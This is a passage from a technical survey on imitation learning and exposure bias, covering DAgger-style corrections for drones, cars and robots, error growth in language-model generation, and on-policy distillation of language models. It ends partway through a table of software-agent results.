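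A simplified model from the same paper, with illustrative numbers added, shows why. Suppose the policy has one parameter, whose best value is 0, and the walker falls if the parameter is more than 0.1 from 0. Each update moves the parameter a tenth of the way towards 0 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The parameter then varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so the walker falls at about two thirds of the checkpoints. Averaging with $\gamma=0.001$ reduces the standard deviation to 0.022, and the walker falls at fewer than one in 100,000 averaged checkpoints. If the cloning loss is half the squared distance from 0, it is only 0.005 where the walker starts to fall, and it does not change abruptly there.

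A cloned policy can therefore fail because training stopped at an unlucky moment, even if the recordings were adequate. This is unlikely to explain the kart's falls, since ridge regression has an exact solution and needs no random updates. But for neural network policies, it makes selection by loss on held-out recordings alone risky. When Foster and colleagues trained Walker2d policies with squared error, policies with nearly equal losses earned very different rewards. With log loss, the held-out loss tracked the reward much better.

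Averaging the weights adds no examples of recovery. In a small informal test, Block and colleagues found that the swings also became much smaller when they collected the demonstrations with DART, which makes the expert correct small disturbances.

### Labelling a drone's mistakes

In the 2011 games, a wrong action led at most to a fall or a lost life. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) applied DAgger to a real quadrotor drone that weighed 420 grams and had one forward-facing camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed, and a linear function of image features set its sideways speed. A pilot flew it in the first round. In later rounds the learned controller flew, while the pilot moved a joystick to show what the drone should have done.

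The pilot had trouble giving good labels in these later rounds, for two reasons. The drone did not respond to the joystick, so he couldn't judge how far to push it and often commanded turns that were too sharp. The labels improved when a line on the camera image showed roughly where his command would have taken the drone. The pilot also had to react to sudden turns that he would not have made himself, so his corrections came late. The researchers solved this by recording the flight and letting him label it afterwards, played back at a third of the speed.

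Ten minutes of flight takes the pilot half an hour to label. In Li and Zhang's comparison, where an interactive label costs $C$ times as much as a recorded action, $C$ is about 3 if only the pilot's time is counted. Crashes can raise it further. The pilot could take over or force a landing to avoid a crash, so the data did not include every situation that the controller would have reached. Ross and colleagues argue that DAgger's guarantee still holds if some policy in the class can stay within the region where the pilot lets the drone fly.

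In an indoor test with artificial trees, the drone avoided every obstacle without help after three rounds. Outdoors, the researchers collected about a kilometre of training flights in each of two areas, again over three rounds.

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | 1 per 12 × 12 m | 1 per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Drone's average distance per failure | about 50 m | about 40 m |
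| The same, without failures due to leaves, branches or the narrow view | about 120 m | about 120 m |
| Pilot's distance | over 220 m with no tree hit | about 80 m per failure |

In the forest, the controller got slightly worse in the second round before improving in the third, which is consistent with DAgger's theory. The later controllers also trained on more data than the first, so comparing rounds does not show how much of the improvement came from labelling the drone's own mistakes.

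In the park, 29% of the failures came from the camera's narrow view. Typically, the drone turned away from one tree, saw another, and turned back into the first, which was no longer in the image. As at the stop sign, more labels could not fix this, because the drone needed information about what it had seen earlier. Another 32% of the failures involved branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see.

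The park controller also flew 100 metres through a separate, slightly denser area without crashing. But a follow-up project, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), addressed the method's difficulty in transferring to new environments. DAgger had dealt with the distribution shift caused by the drone's own errors, but not the shift caused by moving to a new forest.

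### Corrections or more demonstrations

In a pilot study for the 2016 comparison, Laskey and colleagues had ten people teach a robot to push one object clear of a group on a table. Each person gave demonstrations by steering the robot through the task, and corrections by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 runs of each kind, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on corrections 40%, a statistically significant difference.

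The corrections were often inconsistent, because people had to imagine how the robot would respond to commands it never carried out. Many were also for situations that only a poor early policy would reach, where the right response was complicated and of little use later. In the grid worlds, where a program supplied the labels, expressive learners did equally well with either method. This suggests human labelling caused much of the difference on the real robot, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

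If people label better while they are in control, one option is to disturb them while they demonstrate. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds random noise to the expert's commands. The robot drifts, and the expert steers it back. The learner trains on the expert's intended commands, without the noise, so it does not copy the disturbance, which was one of Pomerleau's worries about having drivers swerve on purpose.

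The size and direction of the noise should match the errors that the learner will make. DART estimates them in four steps:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the learner trains on them.
2. The algorithm measures how far the learner's commands differ from the expert's on demonstrations held out from training. With several motors, it also records which errors tend to occur together.
3. It sets the noise to have the same pattern, scaled to a guess at the total error of the final policy.
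4. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise, and the learner retrains on all the data.

DART matched DAgger's performance in the four simulated tasks. The methods differed most in lost reward and computing time on Humanoid, the most complex task. DAgger collected data with policies that earned over 80% less reward than the expert, while DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%. DART also needed a third of the computing time because it retrained the policy less often. Noise of the same size in every direction worked poorly.

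Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a robot with an arm to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations. Policies succeeded 49% of the time when all the demonstrations were ordinary, and 79% when DART added noise to the last 30. Doubling the guessed error lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because people found the larger disturbances harder to handle. The recovery examples helped, but the test didn't include DAgger, so it doesn't show whether DAgger's labels would have worked as well. Laskey and colleagues also note that noise doesn't help if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

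### Letting the driver take over

Another way to get labels from a person in control is to let the person decide when to intervene. In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the learned policy drives until a human driver thinks the car is in danger. The driver then takes over, steers back to a safe position and returns control. The dataset contains only the initial demonstrations and the driver's actions during these takeovers. This is safer than DAgger and produces more natural labels, but DAgger's guarantee does not directly apply, because the learner receives no labels for states where the driver chose not to intervene.

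Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger's usual way of sharing control makes human labels worse. When control switches at random between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond late to the steering wheel, and the driver may start to overcorrect. In their simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the policy took over more of the driving. They suspect worse labels caused this, but did not measure label quality separately.

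The HG-DAgger experiments also included a test on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three policies started from 10,000 labels, and each method then collected up to 10,000 more over five rounds. HG-DAgger collected fewer labels than planned in its last round because the policy rarely needed help.

| Method | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
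| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Behavior cloning and DAgger each drove about a kilometre in this test. DAgger and HG-DAgger differed by one collision and one departure from the road, which could easily be chance. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. The simulation is better evidence, and there HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

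Takeovers also indicate when a policy is likely to be unsafe. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and used the disagreement between their outputs as a measure of doubt. They recorded the doubt each time the driver took over and averaged the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, runs that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it, and 20 times as many departures from the road. They propose handing control to a more cautious system when doubt exceeds the threshold after training. During training, safety still depends on the driver, so the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react in time.

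## Measurements of error growth in language models

The first mistake in a page of generated text is often hard to spot, unlike a drone crash. To test whether errors grow with length, researchers need either an expert that can judge any prefix the model writes or a score for the text itself. Studies using these two approaches have reached opposite conclusions.

### GPT-2 against a stand-in expert

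Arora and colleagues tested their imitation-learning account of text generation on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The expert, which stood in for human writers, was a copy of GPT-2 trained further on WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. The learner received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued the text up to a length of 512 tokens.

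Let $\epsilon_l$ be the learner's average divergence from the stand-in expert on human-written prefixes, per token, over the first $l$ tokens. Let $L_l$ be its total divergence over the same length on prefixes it wrote itself. If its own prefixes caused no extra trouble, $L_l$ would equal $l\epsilon_l$. The excess error is the percentage by which it is larger:

$$\frac{L_l-l\epsilon_l}{l\epsilon_l}\times 100\% .$$

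| Decoding rule | Excess error | Four-token sequences that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with five candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities | 25% | 16% |

In human text, 3% of four-token sequences repeat.

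The excess rose almost in proportion to length, so Arora and colleagues describe the growth of the total, $L_l$, as near-quadratic. The total grew faster than linearly but stayed far below the worst case. Over 500 tokens, the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 500 times $T\epsilon$, while the total under greedy decoding was about 1.6 times $T\epsilon$. If the excess rises steadily from zero to 61%, doubling the length from 250 to 500 tokens multiplies the total by about 2.5, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for purely quadratic growth.

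Perplexity, the usual test score for language models, cannot detect this excess. It is the exponential of the average log loss on human-written text, so it is measured only on the expert's prefixes, as the behavior cloning loss is. It also doesn't depend on the decoding rule, so all six rows of the table, which come from one model, have the same perplexity. When Arora and colleagues varied the length, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with $\epsilon_l$ but only 0.40 with the loss per token on the model's own prefixes. These correlations are across lengths for a single model, so they don't show how well perplexity ranks different models.

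The stand-in expert makes the size of the excess hard to interpret. Its training data included the passages that supplied the prompts, which may have made its predictions unusually confident on the human-written continuations and so raised $\epsilon_l$. The text that GPT-2 wrote was unfamiliar to the stand-in. If the stand-in also tends to continue repetitions, its predictions will match the learner's where a human author would have written something else. Both effects would make the excess look too small. But the stand-in, unlike the learner, had specialised in Wikipedia, so some of the excess could reflect a difference in style that widened as the learner's text moved away from the prompt.

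A small excess error does not guarantee good text. Flattened sampling scored best on this measure, and Arora and colleagues judged its sample the most coherent, but that sample described a fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish" and placed Fort Laramie in Mississippi.

They suspect that accumulated errors also cause the repetition under greedy decoding. However, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found in a synthetic task that a model can also start looping because the right next step is hard to learn, or because its errors at different times tend to be alike. Neither mechanism requires errors to accumulate, though accumulation can make the looping worse.

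### Continuing real and self-written text

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019, later revised) replaced the model's own prefix with real text. If model-generated prefixes make later text worse, this replacement should improve the continuation. The main model was a 16-layer transformer trained on half of WikiText-103. It was given a 20-token prompt, followed by a real or model-generated prefix of 20 to 60 tokens, and generated 20 more tokens by plain sampling.

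The researchers scored these 20 tokens with automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts short word sequences that also occur in reference texts. Real prefixes improved the scores by at most about 1%. The gain did not grow with the length of the prefix, even up to 100 tokens.

Human raters also saw little difference. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated text quality 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 model-written ones. Ratings of how well the text fitted its context differed by about 3%, again with no clear trend. Some of that difference comes from the prefix, because a confused context is harder to fit.

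He et al. then shuffled the words of real prefixes, which lowered the BLEU score of the next 20 tokens by roughly 6% to 9%. The drop was smaller when the model wrote for a while before the scoring began. They use the term "self-recovery" for the model's return to text of ordinary quality after a distorted prefix, instead of getting steadily worse.

Self-recovery in this sense is weaker than the recovery in DAgger's theory, because a model can return to fluent prose and leave a false statement uncorrected, or add a new one. BLEU mostly measures whether the wording resembles Wikipedia. He et al. point out that a model that ignores its context and picks each word independently would easily pass their test.

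### Why the results differ

He and colleagues also ran a test very close to that of Arora and colleagues, although the two papers seem to measure different things, quality of text in the first and divergence from an expert in the second. He and colleagues treated the output of a 16-layer transformer as the true source of text, trained a 4-layer transformer on samples from it, and compared the two models' next-word probabilities on real and self-written prefixes.

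| Study | Measure | Decoding | Loss from self-written prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Divergence from a stand-in expert | Greedy | 61%, rising with length |
| Arora and colleagues | Divergence from a stand-in expert | Plain sampling | 39%, rising with length |
| He and colleagues | Distance from a stand-in expert | Plain sampling | 0% to 3%, no rise |
| He and colleagues | Human ratings of quality | Plain sampling | About 1%, no rise |

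The difference in length explains part of the gap. If the 39% builds up steadily over 500 tokens, the extra error at the 60th token is about 9%. He and colleagues found only about 1% there, so at least one other difference must contribute.

The choice of distance is a likely reason the results differ. Arora and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few strange prefixes on which the learner gives the expert's token almost no probability can dominate the average. He and colleagues used distances that have a fixed maximum. They also trained their learner on text from the same expert they used to evaluate it, whereas GPT-2 was compared with an expert that had a different specialism. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the difference.

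He et al. argue that the effect should be small, using a toy language of two-letter words in which all four combinations of A and B are equally likely. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time, and its probabilities for the next letter are off by 0.4 after A and exact after B. Its average error is 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.36 on prefixes it generates itself, or 1.8 times as large. They think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that writes A very often has probably seen A very often and learned what follows it.

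This reasoning fits plain sampling, which produces each prefix with roughly the probability the model assigns it. Greedy decoding, however, can produce the same loop every time even if the model assigns that loop a tiny total probability. It can therefore reach prefixes that were rare in training, and Arora and colleagues found some of the largest excesses on such prefixes.

### A wrong start in translation

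Serious failures are easier to recognise in translation because the output has to match a source sentence. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English systems on medical text, then tested them on medical text, computing, law, film subtitles and the Koran. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines." The hallucination rate was 1% to 2% on medical text and 33% to 35% on the other kinds.

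To see why the systems did not return to the source, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that a system gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the system gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities for the two sentences were similar. Once the system had started on a wrong sentence, it therefore tended to continue from the words it had already written instead of returning to the source.

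On medical sources, the system favored the correct opening much more strongly, so it rarely made an error at the start. Here an unfamiliar domain causes the first error, and the error continues because the system conditions on its own prefix.

The same finding explains why a more thorough search can make translations worse. Greedy decoding discards an unlikely opening, but beam search with many candidates keeps it, and the high probabilities of its later tokens can give the whole sentence the highest score. In one system, the hallucination rate on unfamiliar text rose from 27% with one candidate to 33% with four and 39% with fifty.

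A training method that uses a translation system's own outputs reduced hallucinations by up to about a fifth. This is consistent with exposure bias being a partial cause of hallucinations, but the method also changes the training objective, so the result does not isolate the effect of training on the system's own prefixes.

### Errors already in the context

Newer studies insert errors into the context and measure what the model does next. Sinha and colleagues designed a task simple enough that failures were unlikely to come from missing knowledge or a bad plan. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer directly, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, made at least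 one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the last total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake could therefore lower the score only by making the model more likely to make another.

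With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and found that increasing model size did not eliminate it. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict the likeliest continuation will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Because they set the error rate themselves, their experiment shows that errors in the history cause the drop in accuracy, which a comparison of good and bad runs could not show.

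*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that, in written reasoning, models made an error in tracking the state of a problem at 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. Hard problems could produce this pattern by causing several errors in a row, even if no error causes another.

A tripled risk also adds less than one might expect. If the risk depends only on the previous step, the long-run error rate is

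$$\frac{0.031}{0.031+(1-0.089)}\approx3.3\%,$$

barely above 3.1%, because 91% of the steps after an error are free of new errors. For errors to grow sharply with length, their effect has to last, either because the model keeps reading a record of many failures or because later steps use a wrong result.

### What reasoning changes

Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the context towards solving the task. Earlier reasoning was also removed from the context, and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their previous answers. Asking other models to think step by step did not eliminate self-conditioning, and asking models to check their earlier answers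 gave mixed results.

Reasoning does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to the problem they were about to solve, with an instruction to check it. The wrong solutions came from a few strong open models, so they were usually not the tested model's own work. The test used problems that those models solved only some of the time.

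GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems fell from 51% to 18%. GPT-5's fell from 86% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. Each set contains only 10 to 21 problems, so the small drops for the strongest models are uncertain. Most of the open models dropped by about 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics.

Models often failed even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle whose solutions can be drawn as trees, their new answers were closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers written without seeing that draft. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy also gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own previous answer, while taking a majority vote among independent answers improved accuracy.

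Both studies tested Qwen3-32B. With reasoning switched on, it was unaffected by a hundred turns of wrong totals, but a single wrong draft lowered its accuracy on one of the mathematics sets from 65% to 41%. The difference is probably due to the task, since a wrong draft gives the model a whole argument about the same problem to copy, while a wrong total gives it little more than a number. *FoE* (2026) describes a similar pattern within a single piece of reasoning, where a later "correction" often changes the wording but keeps the wrong value. Counting visible corrections would therefore overstate how often a model recovers.

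### When the error is also outside the text

If the harm comes from reading old mistakes, deleting them from the context should help. In the running-sum task, models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the most recent turns. Deleting mistakes from the context may not be enough for an agent that uses tools, because they may also be stored in a database or a calendar.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied 319 situations in which an agent had saved a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over from that point, and the researchers measured the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that the new model got right.

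| What the new model saw | Entries it got right |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| A false history in which the agent had saved the correct value | 44% |
| The original history plus a note with no information | 51% |
| The original history plus a true note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |

The false history and the true note both contained the correct value, but only the note included the fact that something still needed repair. The note supplied a correction, as DAgger's interactive expert would, but nobody retrained the model. The test is limited because the mistakes came from another model and because 71% of the runs reached the step limit, so some might have recovered with more steps.

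### Long tasks that succeed

These experiments show that a model's mistakes can raise its later error rate. None of them supports the fixed error rate per token that the $(1-e)^T$ argument assumes. How much this limits a model on long tasks depends on how rare its mistakes are and whether it corrects them. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the model corrected no mistakes, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition.

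METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. As of May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even so, the result rules out the claim that a system writing one token at a time must fail on any long task. The success rate could still decay exponentially with task length. With a constant risk of failure per hour, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on 32-hour tasks. Hours of human work also do not convert into a number of tokens. In addition, an agent that can run its code and read the error messages gets corrections that a model continuing its own prose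 does not.

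## Experiments that train language models on their own outputs

Language models often do worse when their context contains their own mistakes, so one remedy is to train them on such contexts. A model can generate the faulty prefixes itself, but training also needs a target for the next token. Researchers have taken that target from the original text, computed it with a program, or obtained it from a larger model.

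### Scheduled sampling keeps the old target

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) modified teacher forcing by replacing some of the correct earlier tokens with the model's own predictions. A random draw at each position determines which of the two the model receives. The share of correct tokens starts high and falls during training, much like the expert's share of the actions in DAgger. The researchers used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 image captioning competition.

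The target is still the reference text's token at that position. Suppose the reference is "She is going home" and the model has replaced "is" with "will". The prefix is now "She will", but the target remains "going", so the model learns to write "She will going". An interactive expert would have given "go" as the target.

*How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) showed that replacing reference tokens with the model's own makes the training objective inconsistent. Even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true distribution of texts, a different distribution has the lowest loss. The proof needs only two-token texts. When the model supplies the first token, that token has no connection to the reference text, so the target is a random draw from all second tokens. The objective therefore rewards the model for ignoring what it has just written.

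For example, suppose half the texts are "Hong Kong" and half are "New York", and the model supplies the first token half the time. The target after "Hong" is always "Kong" if "Hong" came from the reference, but is equally likely to be "Kong" or "York" if it came from the model. The best prediction after "Hong" is then 75% "Kong" and 25% "York", although "Hong York" never occurs in the data. If the model always supplies the first token, the split becomes 50-50.

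Reference labels stay correct after a learner's mistake if the right label doesn't depend on earlier outputs. In the 2011 handwriting test, for example, the image of each character determined the correct letter, whether or not the learner had misread the previous one.

### Labels that a program can compute

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, using a series of small actions. The usual training method gave the parser one correct sequence of actions, which didn't show it what to do after a mistake. *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing* (Goldberg and Nivre, 2012) describes an oracle that finds the right actions for any partial analysis by counting how many correct links each action would make impossible. If the parser has attached "yesterday" to the wrong verb, that link is lost, but the oracle can still find the actions that preserve all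 the others. This is possible because an analysis is scored by its number of correct links, and the parser's rules determine which correct links it can still make.

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduced LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), which trains the learner on the costs of possible actions instead of on correct actions. The learner builds part of an output, and the algorithm tries each possible next action. Either the learner or a reference policy, chosen at random, then completes the output, and the score of that output determines the action's cost. AggreVaTe also learns from costs, but the expert always finishes the run. Letting the learner finish some outputs helps when the reference policy is poor, because the learner can find actions that work better for it than the reference policy's choices. Trying every action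 is practical for a parser with a handful of actions, but takes a lot of computation for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a dynamic oracle to document search. Its 0.6-billion-parameter retriever looks for all the passages needed to answer a question. Each action selects a whole passage rather than a token, and that passage becomes part of the next query, so a wrong choice stays in the query for the rest of the search. Each training question comes with an ordered list of the passages it needs, so the right label in any state is the first passage on the list that the retriever has not yet found. The label takes almost no computation and remains correct after any number of mistakes.

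The experiment is the clearest available test of the state distribution's effect, because it keeps the model, the loss, the labelling rule and the number of training states fixed. Half of the training states always have error-free histories, and only the other half changes. The score is the share of 1,000 test questions for which the retriever ranks every needed passage in its top five.

| Other half of the training states | Questions with all passages found |
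|---|---|
| Error-free histories (teacher forcing) | 44.6% |
| Error-free histories with wrong passages inserted | 47.9% |
| The retriever's own histories, collected once | 48.4% |
| The same, with a new sample from that collection in each round | 47.0% |
| The retriever's own histories, collected anew in each round | 50.5% |

Artificially inserting wrong passages, much as Pomerleau artificially shifted camera images, gives about half of the gain. Collecting histories once from a teacher-forced retriever gives little more. The rest of the gain comes from collecting new histories as the retriever changes, which supports DAgger's central idea.

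The size of this last gain is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. The method in the last row averaged 49.3% over five other runs, only 0.9 points above the result for histories collected once. A smaller confound is that the loss compares the right passage with wrong ones that resemble the query, so different histories bring in different wrong passages. When Qiu and colleagues drew the wrong passages from the same pool for every state of a question, the gain over teacher forcing shrank from 5.9 to 3.8 points.

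They also tested the retrievers on identical states to see where the improvement occurred. With an error-free history, the chance of finding a needed passage next rose only from 67% to 69%. After one wrong passage it rose from 25% to 36%, and after two or more from 15% to 29%. The retriever had learned mainly to recover from mistakes. Training took 60 minutes instead of 37 and also required an earlier teacher-forced run to produce the first set of histories.

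### A larger model as the expert

No program can compute the right next word of an essay, but a larger model can estimate it for any prefix. Lin and colleagues (2020) used this idea in ImitKD, which trains a small "student" model on a mixture of existing texts and its own outputs, with a larger "teacher" supplying the targets. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024), Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues presented a more general version, GKD, which can train entirely on the student's text. The basic loop has four steps:

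1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. An update to the student's weights brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's on those prefixes.
4. The program discards the answers, and the updated student writes new ones.

The teacher serves as DAgger's interactive expert. Its labels take relatively little compute because it doesn't have to generate any text, and a single pass over a finished answer of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 labels.

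In the third step, GKD treats the prefixes as fixed and ignores how a token affects later prefixes. MiniLLM, by Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), includes that effect by also basing each token's update on how far the student departs from the teacher in the rest of the answer. This discourages tokens that lead to large departures later.

### Two ways to measure disagreement

The Kullback-Leibler divergence gives different results depending on which model comes first. The forward version, familiar from teacher forcing, weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse version exchanges the two models and weights each token by the student's probability:

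$$ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student. In this invented example, the teacher considers two words almost equally good and a third absurd.

| | Teacher | Narrow student | Scattered student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 50% | 98% | 40% |
| "therefore" | 49.9% | 1.9% | 40% |
| "banana" | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Forward divergence | | 1.29 | 0.22 |
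| Reverse divergence | | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The forward divergence is lower for the scattered student, because that student gives both good words a high probability. The reverse divergence is lower for the narrow student, which hardly ever writes "banana". If one absurd word can ruin an answer, the reverse divergence is the better choice. But it can also make a student's output less varied, since it penalises the narrow student relatively little for neglecting "therefore".

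Computing either divergence over the whole vocabulary at every position takes too much memory for long answers. As Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines Lab therefore proposed estimating the reverse divergence from the one token the student wrote, using $\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. For the scattered student, this estimate is about $-0.22$ whenever it writes a good word and 5.3 when it writes "banana". The average is the correct 0.88, but individual estimates are noisy.

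### What carries over from DAgger

DAgger's guarantee for Follow-The-Leader does not apply to on-policy distillation, which makes small updates on fresh text instead of retraining on all the data collected so far. On-policy distillation is closer to online gradient descent, another no-regret method, whose guarantee requires a loss that is convex in the weights. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so there is no proof that training will reach a low loss on the student's own prefixes.

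The teacher's probabilities contain more information than DAgger's labels, which are single expert actions. One such action would show that "so" is acceptable, but the probabilities also show that "therefore" is just as good.

If training reaches a low enough loss, the student's average score is guaranteed to be close to the teacher's. The reverse divergences at each prefix of an answer, summed over the prefixes and averaged over the student's answers, equal the divergence $K$ between the two models' distributions over whole answers. By Pinsker's inequality, the student's average on any score between 0 and 1 is then at most $\sqrt{K/2}$ below the teacher's. For example, $K=0.02$ guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. Real students have much larger divergences. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a divergence of about 0.10 per token after training,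 which would add up to 100 over 1,000 tokens. The bound is then about 7, which is useless for a score that cannot exceed 1.

### Gains and losses with small students

*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained on answers to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by imitating more recorded answers would take 9 to 30 times as much computation. This estimate is weaker evidence than the measured improvement because it extrapolates from smaller datasets to 2 million prompts.

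*Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation* (Jang, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that comes closer to testing the effect of the state distribution. The standard methods in the first two rows both train a student to match a teacher's probabilities, one on fixed texts and the other on texts the student generates.

| Training | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programs correct at first attempt (HumanEval) | Dialogue summaries preferred by a judge |
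|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed texts | 33.4% | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Student's own texts | 35.1% | 22.9% | 54.3% |
| Student's own texts, with a modified target | 39.9% | 29.0% | 56.5% |

Training on the student's own text helped slightly in mathematics, made programs worse and left summaries unchanged. Jang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the student's poor early answers, some of which stopped before doing any calculation, and to a target too far from what the student could yet produce. Their modified target is proportional to $\pi^*\pi^{\beta}$, where $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $\pi$ is the student and $\beta$ falls to zero during training. If the teacher gives one word 90% and the student gives it 1%, with the rest on a single alternative, the target at $\beta=0.5$ gives that word about 48%. In mathematics, changing the target added 4.8 points, compared with 1.7 from switching to the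 student's own text, so a better loss can matter more than a better state distribution.

Training on their own outputs changes behaviour most clearly in compressed models. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the precision of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 16 bits per weight to an average of 2.79. After training to match a teacher on fixed texts, the compressed model recovered most of its ability to answer short questions, but on 200 problems from the MATH-500 test, 70% of its answers ended in a repeated phrase. After further training on its own answers, 17% did, compared with 12% for the uncompressed model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2%.

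This further training also rewarded correct final answers and switched from the forward to the reverse divergence, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to the student's own prefixes. On GSM8K, the compressed model slightly outperformed the uncompressed one, by 43.1% to 41.6%. Repairing the damage from compression would not be expected to raise the score above the uncompressed model's, so the rewards or the larger teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably contributed. Chen and colleagues report that continued training on fixed texts, with the same data and number of updates, gave much smaller gains, which rules out extra training as the main cause but does not rule out the rewards. The mathematics phase lasted only 80 to 140 updates, each on 32 answers.

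### DAgger for software agents

In each turn, a language-model agent may search files, edit code or run a test, and the result becomes part of its next prompt. Li and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software. The teacher model was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

At each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, chosen at random. At every turn, the teacher also writes the action it would have taken, and the student learns to reproduce it. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it would also work with commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. But the teacher must write a full response at every turn, which takes longer than reading the student's finished answer.

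In a variant, the student acts alone for a random number of turns, up to 40, and the teacher finishes the run. Li and colleagues call it AggreVaTe-style, although its labels are the teacher's actions rather than costs. They tested the agents on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
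| None on these tasks | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
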